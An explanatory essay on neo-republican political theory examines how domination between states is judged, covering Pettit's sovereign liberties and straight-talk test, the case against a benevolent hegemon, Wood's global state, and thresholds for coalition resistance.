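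| Power to reverse | No domination if they can use it and share control of its standards | Not arbitrary if the court follows known rules |

Giving a court the last word creates a new power, which may itself need checking. *Democracy and judicial review* describes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objection that courts that overrule legislatures replace the votes of ordinary citizens with majority voting among a few unelected judges. Richard Bellamy, who draws on Pettit's republicanism, also objects to this practice. A neo-republican who agrees with them could let the court cancel a minister's decision but not a statute, though a minority would then have less protection against the legislature. This is less of a problem for Lovett, who requires only that rules reliably constrain the judges.

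Each of the four checks can also work well or badly. To use invented figures, a spiteful minister's chance of getting her way might be 0.95 if she must hold a meeting, 0.8 if she must publish reasons, 0.5 if the residents can delay her past an election and 0.1 if a good court can stop her. If the court costs a year's wages and takes ten years to decide, her chance might rise to 0.7, and the residents would be better off with the power to delay her. A formal power to reverse decisions may therefore leave people more dominated than a weaker-sounding power that they can actually use.

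Contestability is then a matter of degree, and so is popular control. *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (Pettit 2024) defines democracy by how far a country's institutions give ordinary people shared control. Pettit said in 2016 that even the best existing states fall somewhat short of the control he has in mind, and that for now we may have to aim to approximate it to some threshold. He doesn't say where that threshold lies. The tough-luck test is his guide, but it is no more precise than the eyeball test, and it doesn't settle whether a 0.1 chance that a spiteful decision will succeed gives the residents good reason to suspect spite.

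## How is domination between states judged?

Citizens might share control of their government as fully as Pettit wants, yet a stronger country could still decide what that government may do. Pettit therefore adds that a people is free only if no outside power dominates the state that acts for it.

### Why the domination of a state matters

It isn't obvious why the domination of states should matter in a theory about persons. In 2016 Pettit wrote that he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. He is concerned about the domination of states that their citizens control, because anyone who dominates such a state takes some of that control away from its citizens.

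Suppose most voters in a small country want to close a foreign naval base. Their parliament would close it, but renews the lease because the foreign government could cut off the gas supply in winter. The election was fair, and nobody threatened any individual voter. But the voters did not control the decision, and the policy reflects the foreign government's wishes more than theirs.

Pettit accepts some outside limits on a state. A state that signs a treaty on fishing quotas binds itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and its citizens can control whether it signs. The gas supplier's power is different because neither the citizens nor their government agreed to it, and neither can end it.

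*Free states for free citizens!?* quotes Skinner's claim that one can live as a freeman only in a free state. Pettit's version applies only to states that represent their people. If a dictator's neighbours can veto his decisions, his subjects lose no control over him, because they had none. Gädeke objects in *The Domination of States* (2016) that anyone who dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to constitute themselves politically.

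### Sovereign liberties

No country can expect to be free of outside control in everything it might want to do, since some countries want to conquer others. Pettit therefore argues that a people needs protection in its sovereign liberties, as a person does in her basic liberties. Sovereign liberties are the choices that every people can exercise at the same time without outside control.

Pettit says more about what the list of sovereign liberties leaves out than about what it contains. It leaves out military, economic and diplomatic interference with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation. It also leaves out unilateral use of shared resources, such as fishing stocks, unilateral contributions to shared dangers, such as climate change and the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and a state's oppression of its own citizens. Presumably a people would keep control of such things as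 its taxes, schools and constitution.

This list is much shorter than the one European princes enjoyed after the treaties of Westphalia in the seventeenth century, when a ruler could do more or less as he liked within his own borders. Pettit expects states to work out the new list over a long period of debate and compromise, and he sees deciding what belongs on it as a major task for political theorists.

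Trade shows why domination between states is hard to judge. All countries can choose their sugar suppliers at the same time, so this choice looks like a sovereign liberty. But suppose a large country buys most of a small country's sugar and threatens to stop unless the small country repeals a law on food labels. By Pettit's definition this is interference, because the threat attaches a penalty to keeping the law. If the large country had switched to a cheaper supplier instead, it would not have interfered, though the small country's farmers would have lost as much as if the threat had been carried out. The difference is the condition the buyer attaches, which it may never need to state openly.

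### The straight-talk test

Pettit says that "there is no abstract metric" for how well the world must protect these liberties before a people counts as free, and proposes another intuitive test. Under this test, peoples are free in relation to one another to the extent that their representatives can talk straight with each other. They may bargain and use strategy, but nobody has to speak like a supplicant and nobody is entitled to speak like a master. Pettit admits that this test is less vivid and persuasive than the eyeball test.

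One reason may be that diplomats rarely talk straight to anyone. An ambassador from a powerful country may choose her words carefully, and one from a weak country may enjoy being rude. As with the eyeball test, it makes sense to look at why people speak as they do. A country may still pass if its foreign minister won't criticise a neighbour's treatment of its prisoners because he dislikes scenes, but it fails if he keeps quiet because the neighbour could close his country's only railway to the sea.

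Pettit's wording allows for degrees, and a country may well be able to talk straight about some subjects but not others. The minister might argue freely about fishing but say nothing about the railway. Combining these into one judgement is no easier than combining a worker's freedom to speak with her freedom to move house.

Pettit also says that nothing should block straight talk, or at least nothing that states could remedy in the long run. Some allowance for obstacles they can't remedy is sensible, since no treaty will make Luxembourg as large as China. But if this allowance covered every inequality of power that nobody could reverse, a country with a permanent lead over all the others would pass more easily than one whose lead might shrink. Pettit presumably doesn't intend this, because other states may be able to constrain a strong country even when they cannot catch up with it.

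### Control without interference

In *A Republican Law of Peoples*, Pettit distinguishes three ways one agent can control another's choices. It can actively interfere, stand by ready to interfere if the other makes a choice it dislikes, or intimidate the other. Intimidation may require no action, because the weaker party holds back for fear of what the stronger might do. The examples below, which are not Pettit's, apply these distinctions to a strong country and a weaker one.

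| | Interferes | Stands by | Intimidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | It blockades the weaker country's port | It keeps ships nearby in case the port admits a rival's navy | The port turns the rival away before any ships appear |
| Economic | It imposes sanctions after a new mining tax | It follows the tax debate with sanctions ready | Ministers drop the tax because they expect sanctions |
| Diplomatic | It keeps the weaker country out of a trade agreement | It will block entry if the weaker country votes the wrong way at the United Nations | The weaker country votes its way without asking what it wants |

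A list of hostile acts would include only the first column. A historian who counted blockades and sanctions might conclude that the most obedient country was the freest, because nobody ever had to punish it. Pettit thinks the absence of interference between states is too weak an ideal because, as with the kind master, the goodwill of the powerful could bring it about.

Intimidation is the hardest of the three to identify because it depends partly on what the weaker party believes. If ministers correctly believe that a neighbouring state could harm them, it makes little difference that the state has never threatened to. But it is odd to say the state controls them if they are wrong about what it could do.

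Non-state bodies can also control a state in these ways. Pettit's examples include a church that might excommunicate a country's citizens, an armed network that threatens terror, and a multinational company that lets a government know it will move its factories unless the government cuts corporation tax. An international agency can also dominate a state by threatening to withhold recognition or help.

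### Pettit's remedies

In 2010 Pettit proposed that states protect themselves from domination by developing common reasons, setting up international agencies, and forming coalitions of weaker states.

Common reasons are considerations that every state can accept as relevant when they argue about what to do. A country that wants its neighbour's river water can't expect to persuade anyone by saying that it wants the water, but it can appeal to a principle about shared rivers that the neighbour also relies on. Such arguments matter only if powerful states care about losing them. Pettit thinks even hypocrites can care a little. Most states claim to speak for their people and to want a world of equally free peoples, so a state that openly flouts this ideal loses esteem and some influence. This pressure resembles that of the village that would shun a rich man for expelling his critic from the club,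 and it has the same weakness, since a powerful state may care only about its friends' opinion.

International agencies give states a forum for argument and shared rules to appeal to, and some can give judgment when a state breaks those rules. They can also organise aid, which Pettit wants to come from many states because a country that depends on a single benefactor has to keep that benefactor happy. But an agency with enough power to help states may also be able to dominate them. Pettit's chapter *Legitimate International Institutions* compares agencies' power over states with states' power over individuals, and discusses what could make the agencies legitimate, as democratic control does for states.

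The more immediate problem is that agencies are often too weak. Pettit's example is Nicaragua. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training rebels against Nicaragua's government and laying mines near its ports, and that it owed compensation. The United States, which had already walked out of the proceedings, rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It never paid, and a later Nicaraguan government dropped the case.

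Nicaragua got a hearing, a reasoned judgment and a verdict in its favour, which is more than the residents near the prison would get from a right to be heard or a right to reasons. But nobody could make the United States obey. The judgment gave other countries a respectable ground for criticism and probably embarrassed some American officials. This gave the United States slightly more reason not to interfere, but it kept the power to do so.

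For this reason Pettit also wants weaker states to combine. Suppose ten countries each supply 5 per cent of a large country's sugar. The large country will hardly notice if one of them refuses to sell, but it will lose half its supply if all ten refuse, so together they can expect it to listen to them. Pettit adds that weaker states should not rely only on fully international bodies, because strong states may have too much influence in them. He also suggests that countries rich in minerals could agree on environmental standards so that mining companies can't play them off against each other.

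The large country can try to split a coalition by offering one member a better price, and each member may suspect that another has already accepted. A coalition also can't restrain a state that is stronger than all its members combined. Pettit's proposals therefore work best in a world with several strong states, none of them far ahead of the rest.

### The case against a benevolent hegemon

Agencies can't enforce their rulings and coalitions fall apart, so one might propose a simpler arrangement in which one state is strong enough to enforce the rules against everyone else. Such a state is a hegemon, meaning it can interfere with any other state and none can effectively resist it. A well-intentioned hegemon could stop invasions, keep trade routes open and protect small countries from aggressive neighbors. Those countries might suffer less interference than under any other arrangement.

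Pettit rejects this in *A Republican Law of Peoples*. He writes that a hegemon would be "the most unconstrained source of domination, however benevolent its intentions". In his account, every other state faces some check, because a stronger neighbour or a coalition might oppose it. The hegemon could constrain all of them and would face no check itself. A small country under its protection would be like the colonists whose governor stops them from bullying one another. It would no longer have to fear its neighbour, but it would depend entirely on the hegemon's goodwill.

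A new government might change the hegemon's intentions. Even if they never changed, other countries would have good reason to keep the hegemon happy, and their representatives could not speak frankly to it, because they would have to consider what their countries might lose if they voiced disagreement with its plans.

A democratic hegemon can still dominate other countries. Its own citizens may control it, but people in other countries do not vote in its elections. Even if its voters are decent and well informed, everyone else still depends on their decency.

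Political scientists who study relations between stronger and weaker states often sort hegemons by whether they rely on consent or force. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, finds this unsatisfactory because how much coercion a state uses does not reliably distinguish one type of hegemon from another. A neo-republican can explain this by pointing out that a hegemon may seldom use force either because it respects other countries or because they are too frightened to provoke it, and the record could look the same in both cases.

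Pettit's argument about who would have the least constrained power is convincing, but it doesn't establish that a world with a hegemon must contain more domination in total. If the hegemon disarmed a dozen states that had been terrorising their neighbours, whether total domination fell would depend on how we weigh one very intense power against many lesser ones, and the theory provides no such weights. If Pettit is right, though, the protector's kindness would not make the smaller countries free.

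### Wood's case for a global state

Wood concludes that separate states may never be able to secure one another's freedom if a hegemon would dominate everyone and agencies are too weak to restrain the strong. He starts from two ways of ending domination that Pettit describes in *Republicanism*. We can give the weaker party enough power to defend itself, which Pettit calls reciprocal power, or set up an authority that protects it, which he calls constitutional provision. For states, Wood argues, this means either making all countries equally powerful or placing them all under a global sovereign.

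Wood rejects equal power between states. The Scottish writer Andrew Fletcher once proposed that countries defend themselves with forts in their mountain passes, which he thought would make them hard to conquer and unable to conquer others. Wood replies that modern countries would still have tanks, aircraft and ships, and could send more of them abroad if forts made them safe at home. Much of the research into defence against cyber-attacks also helps attackers. If more countries could fight small wars, the civilians caught up in them would be at the mercy of soldiers, a severe form of domination.

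Military equality would not remove economic power, so a country that nobody could invade might still have to please whoever bought its exports. To make countries equal in every respect, someone would have to break up the large ones, whose people might be strongly attached to them. Wood concludes that the strategy defeats itself, because carrying it out would take at least as much domination as it removed.

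Wood also rejects a voluntary league of the kind Immanuel Kant proposed. Even if every country joined, sincerely accepted republican principles and lived up to them, members could still leave whenever they liked, and the league could not coerce them. They would be like kind masters, because nothing would force them to go on behaving well.

This leaves a global state, which Wood wants to keep as small as possible. It would protect its members' equal sovereign liberties, control enough military force to do so, and tax members to save the poorest from destitution. Members could challenge its decisions through courts, protest and the press, and would otherwise run their own affairs, as in a federation. Wood suggests that allies such as the NATO countries might begin it by pooling their forces. Small neighbours would then want to join, then their neighbours, and so on.

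Wood's argument depends on a strict standard, a guarantee against interference, which no country gives its own citizens. Ingham and Lovett's moderate standard requires only that interferers can generally expect punishment. By that standard, a league could do a good deal to reduce domination between states if its members reliably imposed sanctions on any country that attacked another. A middling power would have to take such sanctions seriously, but a superpower might not, so Wood's argument is stronger for the most powerful states than for the rest.

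Wood's global state would hold the force that its members had given up, and by Pettit's later account they would need to control that state, not merely challenge it. Wood says that the people it governs can keep watch over it. Within a country this is plausible when citizens know that others will join them in resisting an abuse. It would be much harder for people who share no language, press or history of protest, and whose national armies now belonged to the government they were resisting. There is also a problem in the early stages, when small countries would join because a huge military union had appeared next door, which looks a lot like intimidation. Wood notices this difficulty and calls it temporary, provided that any country can join, but it would persist for countries that would rather stay out.

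Some republicans doubt that a global state could be democratic. Miglino sorts their doubts into three arguments: that nobody could leave such a state, that its people could not define themselves without outsiders, and that it would be too big. He attributes the last to Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, and finds problems with all three.

Wood says that Pettit resists a global state because states have special responsibilities to their own citizens. In 2016, however, Pettit allowed that a world state might serve the republican ideal better, but set the possibility aside because he thought it very unlikely. He argued that a state that gave up its power alone would let another state take its territory, and he didn't expect all states to give up their power together.

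### Can a state be dominated by nobody in particular?

Laborde and Ronzoni agree with Pettit that states should remain central, but they worry more than he does about the global economy. In *What is a Free State?*, they argue that globalisation releases forms of unchecked power that give states and private bodies new opportunities to dominate states. A state can then be legally independent and hold fair elections but still be unfree, which exposes its citizens to domination too. On this view, a free state needs both secure borders and the power to govern its economy. Laborde had already argued in *Republicanism and Global Justice* that republicans should try to curb the global inequalities behind what she calls capability-denying domination.

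The philosopher Mark Rigstad thinks that Pettit's theory can't deal with this kind of problem. He argues that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and overrates how far a state can secure its citizens' freedom by itself. He also argues that Pettit treats domination too narrowly, as something that identifiable agents impose on purpose or through negligence, and so misses structural domination, which results from the way a whole system works.

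Suppose thirty countries tax companies at 25 per cent. One of them cuts its rate to 20 per cent to attract factories, and within a few years the others follow. No company has threatened anyone, and no government wanted to harm the rest. In the end each country has about as many factories as it began with and less money for schools, and no party dares to offer the old rate to voters who want it back.

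Pettit's answer depends on whether anyone has power over the governments. If one large employer could ruin a country by leaving, it dominates that country even if it never threatens to leave. If the investors are thousands of small firms that cannot act together, they cannot ruin a country either individually or as a group. In that case, Pettit would have to say that the system limits what voters can do without making them unfree. He uses the phrase "structural domination" only for conditions that help some agents dominate others, though he adds that reducing domination by agents will often mean changing those conditions first.

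Rigstad's charge is strongest for the small investors, since a voter is likely to care more about the school budget than about whether an agent is to blame. But it doesn't lead to very different policies. Pettit wants states to guard against companies that push them to compete in cutting taxes, relaxing workplace rules and lowering environmental standards, and a treaty setting a minimum tax would help whichever kind of investor was responsible. In practice, the two views differ in how much priority they give the treaty. For Rigstad it could remove an injustice, while for Pettit it might only give governments more room to act, and other uses of their time could matter more.

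The complaint about separateness raises a different difficulty, which is that the straight-talk test can miss domination that crosses borders. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice*, distinguish international justice, which concerns relations between states, from transnational justice, which also covers this kind of domination. Their examples include undocumented immigrants, who live under the threat of deportation, and communities that have to accept an aid programme from an organisation they can't hold to account. The representatives of two countries might pass the test by talking straight to each other while a migrant from one was at the mercy of an employer in the other. Pettit can say that the host country owes her protection under its own laws, but she doesn't vote there.

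### A test from international economic law

Pettit's theory also makes assumptions about how international law and institutions work. Thomas (2015), in *"Globalising sovereignty"?*, tests these against legal practice, mainly in international economic law, and considers which may need revising. This field is a useful test because its trade and lending institutions are among the most developed that states have created, and countries join them by treaty.

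Antigua and Barbuda's dispute with the United States at the World Trade Organization shows that a weak state can win its case and still be unable to enforce the ruling. Antigua, with fewer than 100,000 people, complained that American restrictions on online gambling broke the trade rules, and won. When the United States did not comply, the organisation authorised Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property. The United States kept its restrictions, and Antigua was still seeking a settlement years later. Pettit allows retaliation as a possible exception to the ban on interference, but a right to retaliate is much more useful to a country whose retaliation would hurt the other side.

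A poor country that joins a trade body because its exporters would lose too much otherwise may be much like the worker who signed away her protection against dismissal. The country's consent to the treaty shows that joining was better than staying out, but whether the other members dominate it depends on what they can do to it afterwards and whether it can stop them.

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that can't pay their foreign debts, is harder to classify. It usually attaches conditions to its loans, such as cuts in public spending. By Pettit's definition this would not be interference if the country could refuse the loan, but a government that will run out of money for fuel and medicine next month can't easily refuse. The Fund is multilateral, as Pettit wants aid to be, but its members' votes depend largely on the size of their economies, and the United States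 alone has enough votes to block the most important decisions. Wood objects that when all the donors of multilateral aid can withdraw, the recipient depends on the arbitrary power of many states instead of one. It isn't even clear that the Fund's members are equally able to withdraw its support, so a borrower may still have good reason to pay special attention to the US government's views.

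## Does accepting some international domination commit a theorist to accepting more?

Most neo-republicans who write about world politics want to reform the system of states and don't expect to replace it. For now, then, they put up with a world in which the United States could ignore a judgment in Nicaragua's favour. Someone who wanted a single country to lead the world might use this against them:

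1. The present international order contains domination.
2. Neo-republicans accept the present order.
3. Domination varies only in degree.
4. So neo-republicans cannot rule out more domination on principle.

The conclusion is ambiguous. If it means that neo-republicans have no reason to object when domination increases, it doesn't follow. Someone who tolerates a neighbour's piano can still complain when he takes up the drums, although loudness varies only in degree. In his 2026 draft, Pettit holds that any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent, so on his view every increase counts against an arrangement.

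The conclusion might instead mean that any increase in domination, however large, could be acceptable to neo-republicans if it brought enough benefit. This is a more serious challenge, because a very powerful country might bring great benefits, such as an end to wars between its neighbours. Whether the premises support this conclusion depends on what neo-republicans have accepted, and on whether anything important changes as domination grows.

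### How much domination does the present order contain?

It's hard to deny that the present order contains domination. *The Republican Moment* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes a return to openly imperialist politics, with great powers free to threaten democracies "from Ukraine to Greenland". Russia invaded Ukraine, which is interference on any definition. The Greenland case is closer to what worries neo-republicans in particular. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to get the island, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, which gave Denmark good reason for fear without any invasion. Buckinx and colleagues add companies rich enough to disregard a country's labour laws, and indigenous peoples ruled by the states that colonised them.

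But some relationships contain much more domination than others. France is far larger than Luxembourg, but to bully it, France would have to break European Union treaties, and other members would have their own reasons to object. The two countries' ministers can probably disagree in public without anyone in Luxembourg worrying about the consequences. A neo-republican may therefore be content with how France treats Luxembourg and appalled by how Russia treats Ukraine. Accepting the small degree of domination in the first relationship doesn't commit her to accepting the much greater degree in the second.

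### What does it mean to accept domination?

A theorist who accepts some domination only because it can't be changed isn't committed to accepting more. Pettit seems to accept the present international order mostly in this way. He keeps the system of states because he thinks we are stuck with it, and he does not claim that it treats weaker countries well. In 2016 he called his ideals for the world "relatively utopian" and wrote that the actual world "falls far short" of them.

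In the same article, Pettit allows that for now it may be realistic to aim only at "a certain threshold of approximation" to his ideal. He is writing about citizens' control of their own states. The remark could naturally apply to relations between states too, since he treats a people's internal and external freedom as two aspects of one ideal, but he doesn't apply it that way himself. Even if he did, it would not justify accepting more domination. If the world has not yet reached the threshold, aiming for it means reducing domination.

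If accepting domination means recognising that we can't remove it, neo-republicans have to accept more of it only if we can't prevent the increase. States differ in their power to do so. A small country may be unable to do anything about a great power's growing lead, and its government might sensibly plan around that lead. The great power doesn't have that excuse, because it can decide what to do with its lead and whether to let others check it.

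People also accept things that are bad but worth it. The patient might accept a drug's side effects because the drug will save her life. A neo-republican might similarly accept large countries because, like Wood, they think breaking them up would involve more domination than it removed. This reasoning can justify more domination, but only if the benefits are greater too. If doubling the dose would make the patient sicker without improving her chances, accepting the first dose gives her no reason to take the second.

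Finally, people accept domination that is too slight to complain about. Someone who thinks that a people is free once it has adequate protection may not mind whatever power others still have over it. She could then accept somewhat more domination, but only up to the point where the people's protection stops being adequate. Relations between France and Luxembourg might fit this account, but the whole present order can't, because many countries fail Pettit's straight-talk test by a wide margin.

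The argument is persuasive only if we overlook these differences. Neo-republicans accept the present order mainly because they don't know how to get rid of the domination in it. They would have to be open to more domination only if they had accepted the existing domination as a fair trade for some benefit.

### Does domination vary only in degree?

Gradual changes in a quantity can have abrupt effects. In a parliament of 100 members, a party that goes from 49 seats to 51 gains two seats, the same as one that goes from 30 to 32. But once a party has 51, the others can no longer outvote it. We can therefore accept a party with 49 seats and still have a principled basis for treating 51 as different.

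Pettit's account also implies that the scale has an upper end. In what he calls the limit case, an agent can interfere without loss, difficulty, opposition or obstruction. Between states, even very unequal ones, the state that interferes nearly always loses something by it. If one state came close to the limit case in its relations with every other state at once, neo-republicans would have to decide whether its domination differed only in degree from the domination already found between states.

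### Weighing domination without drawing a line

On a purely scalar view, domination differs only in degree. More of it always needs more justification, but no amount is impossible to justify. The philosopher James Bohman's position, as Buckinx and colleagues present it, fits this view fairly well. He argues that republicans should focus on reducing injustice, because they aim to minimise domination, not to achieve perfect justice. A theorist with that aim doesn't need a threshold to know that a change is for the worse.

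A theorist who accepts some international domination needs a view on changes that are worse in one respect and better in others. In note 7 of *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit considers whether an all-powerful benevolent state could be better. Nothing in the definition of domination rules this out. If domination between states is pro tanto bad, a world with such a state could be less free than ours and still better on the whole, because it had less war or less poverty. Pettit claims that a hegemon would be the least constrained dominator, but we can't infer from this how much peace would make up for the lost freedom.

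A scalar theorist who dislikes this result can hold that the benefit needed to justify domination rises steeply with its degree. Suppose, for illustration, that a relationship's degree of domination is *d*, from 0 for none to 1 for Pettit's limit case, and that the benefit needed to justify it is *d*/(1 − *d*). The required benefit is then 1 at *d* = 0.5, 9 at 0.9, and 99 at 0.99. It grows without limit as *d* approaches 1, so no finite benefit could justify complete domination. The theorist has set no threshold below 1, but in practice she would reject hegemony almost as firmly as someone who had.

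The theorist would have to explain why further domination becomes harder to justify as it increases. One plausible reason is that the last remaining checks matter more than the earlier ones. If a small country has ten ways of deterring a stronger one, it can lose one and still have some protection. If it has only one, losing it leaves the country entirely dependent on the stronger one's goodwill. But a theorist who gives this reason already treats the loss of the last check as special, which is most of what defenders of a threshold believe.

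### Can benefits make up for dominating a state?

A would-be hegemon might claim to reduce domination by protecting people from their own governments. Pettit argues similarly about oppressive states. Gädeke quotes him, in *The Domination of States*, as saying that it "would be madness" to hold up such a state's freedom from outside control as an ideal, since this could license mass murder. In 2010 Pettit called the domination of a corporate body a pro tanto evil that may have compensating effects if the body serves only a few of its members. Laborde and Ronzoni likewise accept that outsiders might, in exceptional circumstances, have to breach a failed or oppressive state's basic non-domination to reduce domination overall.

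None of these writers defends a hegemon, but a hegemon could borrow their argument. If outsiders may control one cruel dictatorship because this frees its subjects, a state strong enough to control every such dictatorship might seem to have an even better case.

Gädeke rejects the argument even for one dictatorship. In her example, a dictator rules a small country, A, which a far more powerful neighbour, B, dominates. Rebels overthrow him and try to set up a free state. They can do so only while B is pleased or indifferent, so the people of A lack the power to decide what kind of state to have, before and after the revolution. We could add that B helped the rebels. Its help would be a real benefit, but the new constitution would still survive only with B's permission.

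Gädeke gives three reasons for thinking that benefits to individuals cannot justify dominating their state, one of which is that the benefits are very hard to add up. Even an oppressive government may enforce contracts and keep the currency stable, which gives its citizens some protection against powerful outsiders. Outside control may also strengthen the people it is supposed to restrain. Rainer Forst, whom Gädeke cites, describes people living under governments, elites or warlords that work with global actors and are partly dominated by them. Critics of democracy promotion say that elections imposed from outside have often entrenched the elites already in power.

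Another reason is that the state best placed to produce the benefits will probably be the strongest one available. If it alone decides whether they are large enough, it already has the unchecked power it is trying to justify. Gädeke concludes that only shared institutions can make arbitrary power non-arbitrary, and that a moral justification cannot, however good it is.

Her remaining reason is that the argument treats domination like a single act, when it is a lasting relationship. An army can enter a country, stop a massacre and leave. Domination can't be used selectively like this, because a state with unchecked power has that power on every other question too, and nobody can predict how it will use it. Gädeke still thinks that outsiders may interfere if institutions that dominate nobody authorise them to, but then there is no domination to justify.

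Her point about who decides is the strongest of these. It shows that a hegemon can't make its power legitimate by listing its good deeds. Pettit would accept this, since he says the same about benevolent colonial governments. The benefits are hard to add up, which is a good reason for caution, but sometimes the balance is clear. People facing genocide might reasonably prefer to live at the mercy of a decent foreign power, and they can reach this judgement without having power over anyone. Gädeke could say that they have a claim to be rescued by a body that doesn't dominate them. They do, but that claim is of little use to them if no such body exists or is willing to act.

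The answer depends largely on whether non-domination is something to maximize or something each people can claim. If it should be maximized, freeing ten peoples from their dictators could outweigh dominating an eleventh. If each people has its own claim, the gains of the ten don't answer the eleventh's complaint, just as slightly faster hearings for thousands of office workers didn't answer the complaint of a live-in servant. Gädeke treats non-domination as a claim. Pettit in effect does too when he says that everyone should have adequate and equal protection, though he treats it more like a quantity in his remarks about compensation.

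If Gädeke is right, a theorist can tolerate existing domination while denying that anything justifies it. She wants states to build common institutions that gradually bring power under control. These include regional groupings to balance very strong states, and guaranteed aid funds so that poor countries need not rely on a donor's goodwill. She tolerates the present order only as a starting point, so her tolerance does not help justify a hegemon's power.

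### Refusing to accept the present order

Someone could also deny that neo-republicans should accept the present order at all. *Anarchism and non-domination* (2019) recovers the classical anarchists' use of republican ideas about tyranny and slavery, and argues that the modern state and private property are obstacles to freedom as non-domination rather than means to it. On this view, neo-republicans are too conservative because they commit themselves to the state in advance. Forst is less radical. According to Buckinx and colleagues, he holds that where none exist, justice requires people to set up institutions in which the powerful must justify themselves. He also sees a tension in Pettit's realism, which partly consists in assuming that the system of states will survive.

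Anyone who takes one of these positions can reject the argument for more domination, since they never accepted the domination we have. It is less clear what they should say about a hegemon. If they held that every state dominates everyone equally, they would have no special reason to resist a state that dominated the others. They are more likely to say that a hegemon would be worse than a dozen rival states, but then they are comparing degrees of domination and face the same questions about trade-offs as everyone else.

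Pettit has a more practical objection to ideals of this kind. He thinks a political ideal is only an "aesthetic", a kind of wish-list, unless it identifies someone who could act on it. States exist and can act, so he addresses his theory mainly to them. Forst could fairly answer that abolishing slavery once seemed unrealistic. But an ideal that nobody can yet act on doesn't help a small country decide what to do this year about a neighbour that is pulling ahead.

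### Where could a threshold fall?

A threshold is easier to defend against the charge of arbitrariness if something changes there. The change might be in any of at least five features of an arrangement between states: whether weaker states can leave it, whether they can contest its decisions, whether they can reverse those decisions, whether their most important sovereign liberties are beyond its reach, or whether they can combine to resist the strongest state.

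Being able to leave matters a lot in alliances and trade agreements. Britain left the European Union by giving notice and negotiating, though leaving did it some harm, whereas Hungary could not leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956 because Soviet tanks stopped it. A theorist could reasonably say that an alliance dominates its members once they can no longer leave peacefully and without ruin. But this test doesn't address domination through sheer strength, because leaving a treaty doesn't take a country out of range of another's missiles. Leaving one great power's orbit has also often meant entering another's, and in a world with only one great power there would be no other to turn to.

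Contestability is harder to use as a threshold because it varies so much. Nicaragua and Antigua both challenged the United States and won, but neither could enforce the result. If the test is only whether a country can make a challenge, almost any hegemon could pass it by setting up a complaints office. If the test is whether a challenge can succeed against the strongest state's wishes, someone must be able to compel that state.

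The hegemon's own courts might constrain its power over foreigners. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled, against the government's wishes, that foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. This check benefited other countries' citizens, but they had no share in controlling the court, and Americans could have changed the constitution it relied on. Lovett cares only whether rules effectively constrain power, so on his view a hegemon with strong courts and laws protecting foreigners might dominate very little. Pettit would object that foreigners still depended on what the hegemon's citizens were willing to put up with.

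The test of reversibility has to be whether the weaker states can end the arrangement without the strongest state's agreement. People who can undo an arrangement can correct their mistakes, but a master's power to free his slave whenever he likes doesn't make the slave any freer today. A lead that will probably fade in ten years is less alarming than a permanent one, but the leading state could use those ten years to make it permanent.

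A theorist might instead ask which choices the power can affect. A country that controls the world's supply of some luxury can raise its price but can't dictate anyone's constitution. If its power could not restrict other peoples' sovereign liberties, Pettit would say that it doesn't dominate them as peoples, however rich it became. This test is sensible for narrow kinds of power, although states have not agreed on a list of sovereign liberties. But general military or economic strength can affect every choice on any plausible list. If a hegemon with that strength has never interfered with other countries' schools or taxes, the reason may be that it hasn't wanted to, even though it could.

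When a state is strong in general, the results of most of these tests therefore depend on whether other states can resist it together. If they can, they may be able to enforce a judgment, protect a country that leaves, or end an arrangement that has gone wrong. Otherwise, they have to hope that the strongest state restrains itself.

### When can weaker states still resist?

Suppose that four countries have strengths of 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a fifth is stronger than any of them. (Real strength is not a single number.) Together the four have 13. If the fifth has 10 or 12, they can outmatch it together, although none of them comes close alone. If it has 14, they can't outmatch it even together.

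The leader's position improves before its strength reaches 13. At 10, the coalition needs both countries of strength 4 and the one of strength 3, but not the weakest. At 12, it needs all four. The table shows how many possible coalitions are stronger than the leader, and the chance that one forms if each country joins independently with a probability of 0.9 or 0.6.

| Leader's strength | Coalitions stronger than the leader | Chance if each joins with probability 0.9 | Chance if each joins with probability 0.6 |
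|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the countries are reliable, a leader's move from 12 to 14 is important, because the chance of successful resistance drops from about two in three to zero. If they are unreliable, the same step matters much less, because resistance to a leader at 10 or 12 is already unlikely to succeed.

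Free-riding is one reason countries are unreliable. Standing up to the leader is a burden, and a country benefits from a check on the leader whether or not it helped provide it. If the leader's strength is 8, any three countries can outmatch it, so each has a reason to leave the job to the others. If two do, the remaining two are too weak. If the leader's strength is 12, the coalition needs every country, but each can still hold back some of its strength and hope the others make up the difference. Together they can spare less than 1 of their 13. The leader also needs only to buy off or frighten the weakest country to break the coalition, and every member knows this when deciding whether to take the risk.

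The actual threshold is therefore below 13. If the four countries usually commit four-fifths of their strength, they can bring 10.4 against a leader, which is not enough to match one at 12. If they commit 70 per cent, they can bring 9.1, which is not enough to match even a leader at 10.

Lovett and Pettit's distinction between capable and merely potential teams gives neo-republicans another reason to draw the line lower. To be consistent, neo-republicans should apply the distinction to countries. Four states that have never trained together and can't agree on who would command are only a potential coalition, so by this standard they don't check the leading state. An alliance with joint exercises and a common command does check it, so the same state might dominate everyone before the alliance forms and not afterwards.

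However, countries can resist a stronger leader. A war between a leader of strength 14 and a united group of strength 13 would be ruinous for both, so the leader might prefer to leave the group alone. A country of strength 3 with nuclear weapons may be able to deter invasion by itself, though it probably couldn't use them to stop the leader from cutting off its trade. A leader would need a strength well above 14 to threaten a united, well-armed group without risking heavy losses. But countries are seldom that united, so the leader can deal with them one at a time.

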